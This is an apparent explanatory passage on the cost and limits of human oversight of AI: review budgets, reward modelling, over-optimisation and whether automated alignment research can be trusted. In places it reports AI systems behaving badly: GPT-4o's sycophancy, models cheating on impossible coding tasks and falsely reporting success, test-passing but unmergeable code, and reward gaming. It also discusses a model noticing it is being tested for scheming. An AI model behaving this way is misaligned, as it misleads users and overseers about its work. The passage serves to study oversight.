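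After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. It admitted in its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Most of these measures add a different kind of evidence or give existing evidence more authority, rather than collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

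### The argument that approved research could be wrong

OpenAI could see its mistake within days because millions of people were using the model. Bowkis and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a case where the correction might come too late. A developer uses AI agents to do alignment research and combines their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is not to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be confidently wrong, even assuming that the agents themselves are not scheming.

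Their first premise is that this work depends on fuzzy tasks. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to find out whether it causes serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Work that looks routine also requires smaller judgements. An agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous record and what to report.

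They then argue that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Physicists corrected the error after later experiments and theory exposed it, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The aether example shows that a whole field can share an error for a long time, but not which judgements in alignment research are wrong now, or how many.

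Optimisation pressure makes flaws in reviewers' judgement more serious. If developers train agents on reviewers' verdicts, the errors left in the agents' research will be concentrated among those that reviewers miss. The mathematics supports this premise well, and the GPT-4o case fits it. But the total number of errors need not rise. In the toy population, training removed nearly two-thirds of the bad outputs while making the rest much harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research, and their argument doesn't support a stronger claim.

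Agents may also make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may miss these because they have learned to look for other kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could correct it in seconds. Other clues may be too subtle for a person to see, since language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text.

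The last premise concerns errors that occur together. Suppose that ten research papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five. Copies of the same agent share their training and are likely to share assumptions, and the people who review their work also share biases. The combined assessment could therefore be far too confident even if every paper is sound given its stated assumptions.

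Direct evidence for the whole chain is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models of early 2026 often presented failed work as success. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how often such errors get past a careful reviewer.

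### How much research can people check by ordinary means?

Carlsmith's essay, which appeared a year before this argument, contains the most developed case for more optimism. Carlsmith compares fields by how people evaluate work in them.

Work is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith still thinks people have a good record at this. Researchers can usually test a mistaken interpretation's predictions with further experiments. Formal methods also help, and mathematicians have been fairly good at checking proofs even without software. Progress tends to be slower where these aids are weak, as in economics, where controlled experiments are often impossible.

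In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people think and argue, but no result settles the matter. They also disagree persistently, so Carlsmith trusts human evaluation much less here. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on overall safety strategies and on threats that nobody can yet test.

Much of the rest is experimental, and Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Developers could automate that part first, then use the resulting AI researchers to test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no major conceptual advance is needed to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers.

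Chen, Wen and Kirchner partly test this view in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing, testing and improving ways to train a small model to reduce each fault. The best methods were chosen by benchmark score rather than human approval.

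The top method for each of the ten faults also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. It usually reduced the fault in simulated conversations too, and the gains carried over to larger models. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. That comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

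The experiment supports Carlsmith where a good measurement exists, but the result depends heavily on the measurement. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. People had to choose several benchmarks for each fault, keep one hidden and decide that together they represented the fault well enough. Chen and colleagues picked this kind of work partly because it avoids the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

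The two positions are closest on the final safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that combining varied experiments into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues see a danger of correlated errors at the same step. They disagree more about the individual experiments. Carlsmith expects further tests to expose most mistaken interpretations, while Bowkis and colleagues think that small unchecked judgements could bias many experiments in the same direction. Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith when the faults are well defined. Neither side has comparable evidence for research where the measure itself is disputed.

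### Which failures more reviewing time would repair

With a larger oversight budget, Wen and colleagues' reviewers could have caught the model's errors. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, and a longer set of tests exposed the faulty programs. Thorough checking helps most if it also informs training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for quick human verdicts, the model was correct more often and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

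Suppose that thorough reviewers can recognise 75 of the 100 convincing errors in the toy population and treat them like visibly bad work. If developers train on these reviewers' verdicts, convincing errors level off at about 5% of outputs instead of 17%. But training has selected for the errors that these reviewers miss, so if the same people audit the finished model, they will approve the remaining bad outputs as readily as the good ones.

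With more time, reviewers would catch only some of the mistakes that are unlike human ones. They may spend the extra hours looking in the wrong places until someone happens to find the first instance of an unfamiliar fault. After that, a quick check may be enough to catch every later instance.

More verdicts of the same kind would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, but spending money on a test for sycophancy might have, and so might listening more closely to the few experts who had noticed something wrong. A larger budget is also unlikely to settle conceptual questions where experts share a mistaken assumption, or to reveal that ten favourable studies depend on it. If the assumption leads to a testable prediction, the project can fund an experiment. If it doesn't, extra reviewers will probably make the project's staff more confident without making them more likely to be right.

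## What one careful judgement costs

Extra reviewing time only helps if a project can pay for it. The cost of a set of human verdicts is roughly:

cost = (outputs × reviewers per output × hours per review × hourly pay) + recruiting + training + adjudication

Recruiting includes screening candidates, training includes writing the instructions, and adjudication means settling reviewers' disagreements.

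Because the terms in brackets multiply, moderate increases in several of them raise the cost sharply. If outputs take three times as long to check and reviewers charge twice as much per hour, each verdict costs six times as much. With three reviewers instead of one, it costs 18 times as much.

Longer tasks mainly increase the hours per review, since there is more to read and the later parts may depend on the earlier ones. If a project checks an agent's individual actions as well as the final result, a day's work also produces far more outputs to check than a single answer does. Specialised tasks raise hourly pay and make recruiting harder. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, for labelling tasks that can take several hours.

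Difficult tasks may also need more reviewers per output, because people disagree about them more often. The physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Having a third physician settle those cases would add about 11% to the cost of having two physicians review every case.

### Short outputs: counselling replies and translations

Badawi and colleagues published a breakdown of what human review cost for their benchmark of AI responses to people seeking counselling:

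| Stage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' calibration and scoring manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Reviewers' onboarding and workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main review | 163 | $6,528 |
| **Total** | **218** | **$10,528** |

This paid for 5,324 ratings, at just under $2 each. The main review produced 4,924 of them, covering 4,100 responses, so most responses had only one reviewer. Each rating took about two minutes, and reviewers' time cost about $40 an hour. Putting these figures into the formula gives the cost of the main review:

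4,100 responses × 1.2 reviewers × 0.033 hours × $40 ≈ $6,500

Two minutes is a short time for this task, because reviewers scored ten aspects of each response, answered five yes-or-no questions about it and highlighted the passages that supported their scores.

Preparation took 38% of the money. It included training a seventh reviewer, whose work the researchers later excluded for poor quality. A larger project could spread these costs over more ratings, but the cost of the main review would grow with the number of responses. The five models in the benchmark produced 42,230 responses, about ten times as many as the reviewers rated. At the same price per rating, having each response rated by one reviewer would have cost about $56,000, and by three reviewers about $168,000.

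*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of a more painstaking review. Professional translators examined Russian translations of English passages that averaged 377 characters, or roughly 60 words. They marked every error with its type and severity, and scored each translation for accuracy and fluency. Having one expert review each of 10,000 passages this way would take about 3,542 hours and cost about $48,920.

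Half of the experts' reviews took 14 minutes or less, but some passages took much longer, so the average calculated from the total time was 21 minutes. A manager who multiplied the median of 14 minutes by 10,000 would have budgeted about a third too few hours.

Popov and colleagues also used reviewers who had good English but no formal training in translation. These reviewers would charge $6,500 for the same 10,000 passages, because they worked about twice as fast and charged less than a third as much per hour.

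An automatic evaluator would cost about $1,720, and the experts would cost about 28 times as much. Three language models mark errors separately, then one of them merges the reports. Popov and colleagues tested the evaluator against errors that professional translators had marked. It found 60% of these errors, compared with 47% for another professional and 39% for the reviewers without formal training. But the professional was better at judging which of two translations had the less serious errors, matching colleagues' rankings 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the evaluator.

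Neither price is complete. The human figures leave out recruiting, training, scheduling and quality control, and Popov and colleagues point out that a project must repeat much of this for each new pair of languages. The evaluator's price covers only its use of the models, not the expert work of writing its examples and testing the quality of its verdicts.

### Long outputs: professional work and research code

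The longer tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, were much more expensive to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, which they valued at $86. They collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts judge each output. With 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would cost about $170,000 if each cost as much as a first review.

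That estimate may be too high, because an expert who has already judged one output for a task can probably judge the next one faster. It may also be too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues valued the time at the median wage for each occupation, and they acknowledge that people as experienced as their experts usually cost more.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took on an even longer checking job in *PaperBench*. They asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. To make the attempts gradable, they worked with an author of each paper to divide the task into pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in all, or about 416 per paper. They made each one small enough that an expert who already knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes.

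Even so, grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours in early trials. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. An AI judge did the same grading for about $66. Its F1 score against human grading, which reflects both wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria, was 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. A stronger model cost $830 and scored only 0.84.

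The main experiment gave six models three attempts each at every paper, 360 attempts in all. Grading them all by hand would have cost $432,000, assuming 12 hours per attempt. The cheaper AI judge could do it for about $24,000. But it needed the criteria, which took many tens of hours per paper to write, and people also had to grade some attempts by hand to measure its accuracy.

The human verdicts in these four projects cost very different amounts:

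| What the reviewer judged | Time per verdict | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Short translation, reviewer without formal training | 10 minutes | $0.65 |
| AI counselling response | 2 minutes | $1.33 |
| Short translation, professional translator | 21 minutes | $4.89 |
| Professional task in GDPval | 109 minutes | $86 |
| Attempt to reproduce a research paper | 12 hours (assumed) | $1,200 |

These figures exclude set-up costs. Pay also differs between countries, which is partly why a ten-minute translation review can cost less than a two-minute counselling review. Reviewing a research paper costs about 900 times as much as reviewing a counselling response, mostly because it takes about 360 times as long, while the hourly rate is only 2.5 times as high.

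### What maintainers catch that tests miss

In software, the usual automatic check is a set of tests. Running them on every change costs almost nothing, whereas a maintainer has to read the code. The best comparison of tests with maintainer review is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) ("PR" means pull request). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the agent's change passes a set of tests.

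Four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI, although they may have guessed from the style. A little over half of the models' attempts at issues from these projects passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged a little over a fifth of all the attempts.

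The maintainers' judgement was also imperfect. When METR gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged, they approved only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The models' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested, so the gap is probably not just due to maintainers rejecting good work over small matters of taste.

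The maintainers gave several reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke other code. Others worked, but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can notice problems that a test misses because its writer didn't plan for them.

The choice of check also affects estimates of how capable a model is. METR estimated the length of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements.

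METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but did not report an average. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, estimates how much work remained after an agent had finished. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

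Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get each of the four ready. These are rough guesses about very few changes, by people who did not maintain the projects, but they suggest that a third of the job could remain after the work passed its tests.

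Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because their writers meant them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been uncommon in the SWE-bench sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue.

Both METR studies used models now more than a year old, and the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. Newer agents may well write code that maintainers accept more often. The studies are still good evidence that tests can miss important faults, but the rejection rates do not apply to current models.

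Popov and colleagues found a similar gap between quick and careful human reviews. Professional translators found 65% of the serious errors that their colleagues had marked, and reviewers without formal training found 56%. Annotators in a public translation competition, who spent about 68 seconds per passage, found 27%. Besides having less time, the competition's annotators also followed different instructions, which mainly asked for an overall score and used error marking as a guide to it.

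### Too few labels, or labels too late

Time is a constraint as well as money. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris distinguishes between low throughput, when a budget cannot buy enough labels of the required quality, and high latency, when the labels are good but arrive too late.

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 expert verdicts to train a model on tasks like those in GDPval. At $86 and 109 minutes each, the verdicts would cost $8.6 million and take about 180,000 hours, which is almost 100 people working full time for a year. A developer with a tenth of that budget would have to limit itself to 10,000 verdicts or accept much quicker ones.

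Latency matters most when an agent must wait for approval before continuing. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce an output for a GDPval task. Suppose it had to complete a series of such tasks, each building on the last, and an expert had to approve each result before the next task could start. GPT-5 would spend 96% of its time waiting, even if an expert was always ready to start reviewing.

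Hiring more experts solves only part of this problem. About 24 experts working in parallel could keep up with one agent if the tasks are independent, but if each task depends on the last, the agent still has to wait 109 minutes every time.

Several experts could finish a review sooner by sharing it. In PaperBench, for example, they could divide up the 416 criteria for a typical paper. But each of them would have to read the paper first, so the review would take more working time in total.

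Late labels also make training less effective. Shlegeris notes that this affects online training, where a model keeps learning from verdicts on its own recent outputs. If a developer updates a model every day and reviewers take a week, their verdicts apply to a version seven updates old. The current model may no longer make the mistakes they found, and may make new ones that no reviewer has seen.

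### Is checking always cheaper than doing?

GDPval partly supports the common assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86.

However, a failed check doesn't get the work done. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average time per task is then:

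model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

Here w is the model's win rate, the share of its outputs that experts preferred to a human professional's. Trying the model first saves time only if w is greater than (model's time + review time) / time to do the task. For GPT-5, this threshold is about 113 / 404, or 28%.

| Approach | Win rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert works alone | – | 404 minutes |
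| Try GPT-4o first | 12.5% | 464 minutes |
| Try o4-mini first | 29.1% | 398 minutes |
| Try o3 first | 35.2% | 373 minutes |
| Try GPT-5 first | 39.0% | 360 minutes |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been better off ignoring the model. Reviewing an output took much less time than doing the work, but the expert rejected most outputs and then had to do the work anyway.

With GPT-5, the expert would spend about 11% less time on the work. A better model would save more, but even if every output were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, so the work would go at most about 3.6 times as fast as it does without a model. GPT-5 by itself was about 90 times as fast as the experts.

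These estimates may understate the models' usefulness. They count an output as a failure whenever experts did not prefer it to the professional's, even if it was good enough to use. They also assume that the expert then redoes the whole task, whereas METR's estimates suggest that repairing a nearly finished change can take about a third as long as writing one. But the estimates also leave out the harm that serious mistakes could cause. When other experts reassessed GPT-5's losing outputs, they judged that about 3% would be catastrophic if used in real life.

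Some work clearly takes less effort to check than to do. A school timetable with no clashes may take days to devise, but an administrator can check it in minutes. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem means what they intended. Reproducing the papers in PaperBench may also take longer than grading the attempts. After 48 hours, Starace and colleagues' human participants had reproduced only 41% of the required results on three papers, even counting only the best of three attempts at each, while grading an attempt might take 12 hours. The gap shrinks if grading takes several times longer, as some of their early trials suggest.

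Checking work can also take longer than doing it. Professional translators often work at around 2,500 words a day, which would be about 12 minutes for a 60-word passage. Popov and colleagues' experts spent an average of 21 minutes reviewing one. They had to find and classify every error, and judging only whether the translation was usable would have been much quicker. The gap is wider in security, where a programmer can introduce a subtle hole in a few minutes and a reviewer may need days to find it.

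The effort a careful judgement takes depends mostly on whether the reviewer can confirm the result without repeating the work. This is usually possible when the task is to find one thing that meets clear conditions, such as a timetable. It is much harder to confirm that nothing is wrong or missing. To check that a literature review has left out no important study, for example, a reviewer may have to repeat most of the search.

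Checking takes less time when the reviewer already knows the subject. A software maintainer who knows the code, for example, can judge a change faster than a newcomer, who must first learn how the project works. The person or system that produced the work can also make checking easier by including sources, intermediate results or tests.

The answer also depends on how much assurance the project needs. A two-minute skim takes less effort than doing almost any work worth checking, but a check that would reliably catch a deliberately hidden flaw may take more effort than having a trusted person do the job from the start.

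When an AI system does the work, a project should also compare the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing another. GPT-5 produced a GDPval output for about 76 cents, and an expert's review cost more than 100 times as much. In PaperBench, one 12-hour attempt by an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, a third of the assumed cost of grading it by hand. Human checking can therefore make up most of the total cost even when it costs less than having a person do the work.

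## How training manages with few human judgements

Few developers can pay people to judge every output that a model produces in training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that if judging an output costs ten times as much as producing it, a developer must judge fewer than one output in ten to keep judging from becoming the larger cost. More generally, if judging costs k times as much, the developer must judge less than 1/k of the outputs to stay under that limit.

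At PaperBench's prices, people could judge at most one attempt in three. For GPT-5's work on GDPval, they could judge at most one output in 113, so the model would have to learn from the other 112 without human judgement.

Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning for this situation. The agent attempts a task many times, receives the true reward for only some attempts, and has to learn from the rest as well. For example, the user of the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might inspect the room thoroughly after one shift in fifty. On the other shifts, the robot can still learn how to move around the office and which quick signs, such as a lack of visible dirt, tend to go with a good inspection. Christiano suggested using such signs only as hints about the reward, not as the reward itself.

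The weakness of this proposal is that a few inspections may not give the robot enough information to work out what the user wants, however well it uses its other shifts.

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explains why labels are harder to reuse when training a system to answer questions than when training an image classifier. The right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the model, so one set of labelled photographs can train any number of models. People could also write a reusable set of good answers, but training on it wouldn't reward the system for a good answer that differed from the human one, or for doing better than the people it copied. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but the scores go out of date as the system changes, so people have to keep supplying new ones.

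The essay suggests three ways to save labels:

- train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and use it to train the system;
- ask people only about the cases where their verdict would be most informative, which is known as active learning;
- combine the few labelled examples with the many unlabelled ones.

It also gives a reason to have the evaluator compare answers instead of scoring them. Developers may want stricter standards as the system improves, and they would then have to adjust every score, but they could keep the judgements that one answer is better than another.

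### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward modelling puts the trained evaluator into practice. The model being trained produces two responses to the same request, and a reviewer picks the better one. A reward model gives each response a score, r, and a formula turns the two scores into a prediction of the reviewer's choice:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point raises that to 73%, 2 points to 88% and 3 points to 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

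Suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it predicts a 73% chance that the reviewer will choose A, but the reviewer chooses B. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's, each by an amount proportional to that 73%. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37, so A falls to 0.63, B rises to 0.37, and the predicted chance for A drops to 57%. The scores change more when the model gave the reviewer's choice a lower probability, so each would have moved by only 0.13 if the reviewer had chosen A.

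Training the reward model on a reviewer's verdict adjusts the model's parameters, which also changes the scores it gives to similar responses. One verdict can therefore affect the reward for thousands of responses that no reviewer sees.

The formula also lets the reward model predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If reviewers prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and A's best-fitting lead over B is ln 4, or about 1.4 points. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, A leads C by about 2.8 points. The predicted odds are then 16 to 1, so reviewers should choose A over C 94% of the time. This assumes that all the verdicts reflect a single scale of quality, which was not true of the psychiatrists' verdicts in Jafari and colleagues' study.

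### The 2017 demonstration

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that this could work on tasks that were difficult at the time. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true score.

Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and learned from the reward model's predictions. A program selected pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which clip was better. The reward model was updated to fit all the comparisons collected so far. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the difference is obvious. This limited the reward model's confidence in any predicted choice to 95%.

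Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons produced substantial learning in most cases, although the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than the same number of simulated, error-free ones. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which have no obvious reward formula, using 900 of their own comparisons made in under an hour.

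People saw very little of the training. In the Atari experiments, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. These clips cover 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in a full run. The paper's longer version gives the share as less than 1%, while its conference abstract gives it as about 0.1%.

This nearly passed Christiano's cost test. About 5,000 labels took five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would soon stop mattering much. That conclusion holds only for labels that anyone can give in a few seconds. At $86 each, the cost of a GDPval review, 5,000 labels would cost $430,000.

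The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips showed only an untrained agent's play, so the reward model learned only part of what made play good.

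### Why a small set of labels wears out

The endless rallies are an example of over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimisation develops. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised outputs against those models, and scored the results with the gold standard. This set-up treats the gold standard's approval as true quality, so any loss of quality comes from the smaller models' failure to predict that approval.

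The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose and then fell. The curve fitted this formula:

gold-standard score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1 once n is large. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. The table shows two invented cases, both with α = 1:

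| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold-standard score, better reward model (β = 0.25) | Gold-standard score, worse reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | −0.42 |

With the better reward model, choosing from 100 answers gives nearly the best result possible, and choosing from 10,000 lowers quality only moderately. With the worse one, quality is already falling at 100 answers, and at 10,000 the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random.

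Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, d × (α − β × log d).

More labels raised the gold-standard score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold-standard score, but training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

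Random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Suppose its score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve, and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality. Outputs with high scores then owe part of their score to lucky noise, but three-quarters of the apparent gain is real, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise included more extreme errors than this or the reward models had other kinds of faults.

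A developer can respond by stopping training early or by collecting new labels. Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked no better than stopping early. The developer still needs some new human judgements to know when to stop, because the reward model's own score keeps rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements not used in training.

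### How much a fixed set of labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain in quality ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, which measures the amount of optimisation, and M is the number of comparisons. While K is smaller than ln M, further optimisation improves the model. Beyond that point, the labels limit improvement, and increasing K risks over-optimisation.

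The logarithm comes from a selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If the quality of those responses is a random draw from a bell curve, the best of them will be only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average, so the gain is limited even if the comparisons identify the best response with certainty. This limit grows very slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labels by 500 but raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

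Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and best-of-n sampling from up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved. It still fitted well when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. A formula using ln M without the square root did almost as well in several tests, so the data support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact shape. The team has not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a model that undergoes further training.

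Their theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. A developer who uses each batch of answers to choose the next pairs may get more from the same number of labels.

### Google DeepMind's online method

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a very large saving from asking in this way. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, using four methods:

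- **Offline:** collect every comparison on responses from the original model, then train a reward model, then train Gemma against it.
- **Periodic:** do the same in stages, collecting each new set of comparisons on responses from the latest version of Gemma.
- **Online:** collect 64 comparisons at a time, and slightly update both the reward model and Gemma after each batch.
- **Online with exploration:** also choose which responses to compare, so that each answer is as informative as possible.

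To choose a pair, the last method has Gemma write 16 responses to a request, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small extra networks attached to it, each of which predicts which response would win. The method selects the pair on which these predictions differ most. In one example, Gemma had to classify a comment as positive or negative. The reward model would have learned almost nothing from a choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" showed which answer was right.

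The performance of earlier online methods tended to drop sharply after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for each response. Without the nudge, the signal is the predicted chance that the response beats the other response in its pair, minus one half. A response with a 73% chance of winning gets +0.23, and the other gets −0.23. With the nudge, training encourages the better response slightly more than it discourages the worse one.

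In the experiment, online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000. The paper also projects that online training with a million choices would match the offline method with a billion. That projection comes from extending fitted curves, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

However, all of these choices came from a simulator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It also judged how often the trained models' responses beat the original's. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns the simulator's preferences from far fewer answers. If the simulator has a fault, such as favouring responses that agree with the user, the method may learn that faster too, and it would count as an improvement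 in the win rates.

The simulator was also unusually easy to learn from. It made its choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model assumes reviewers follow. Its choices varied randomly but reflected one fixed set of preferences, whereas human reviewers differ from one another and may change their standards as they work.

It also answered immediately. At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices take about 310 rounds, and each round must finish before the next set of responses can be generated. If reviewers returned every batch after one working day, training would take more than a year. Larger batches would shorten it, but the reward model could be used less often to choose what to ask next.

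Part of the saving also comes from using the offline method as the comparison. Developers already knew that labels on a model's latest responses are more useful than labels on its original ones, and the periodic method did much better than the offline one too. A developer who already collects labels in stages should expect to save less than tenfold.

### Training with written expert feedback

A reviewer who picks one of two responses has to read both, but the choice conveys very little of what they noticed. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more from each judgement by having an expert explain it in writing. They were addressing the situation Shlegeris describes, where experts can judge the work properly but have time to judge only a small part of it.

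Their method repeats a loop:

1. Train the model with rewards from an AI judge of similar ability to the model itself.
2. Stop when the expert's scores show that over-optimisation has begun.
3. Collect written feedback from the expert on the model's latest outputs.
4. Use this feedback to improve the AI judge, then continue training.

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it is important to stop training in time. In the versions that changed only the AI judge's instructions, they checked for over-optimisation about every 50 training steps, using 100 fresh expert judgements each time.

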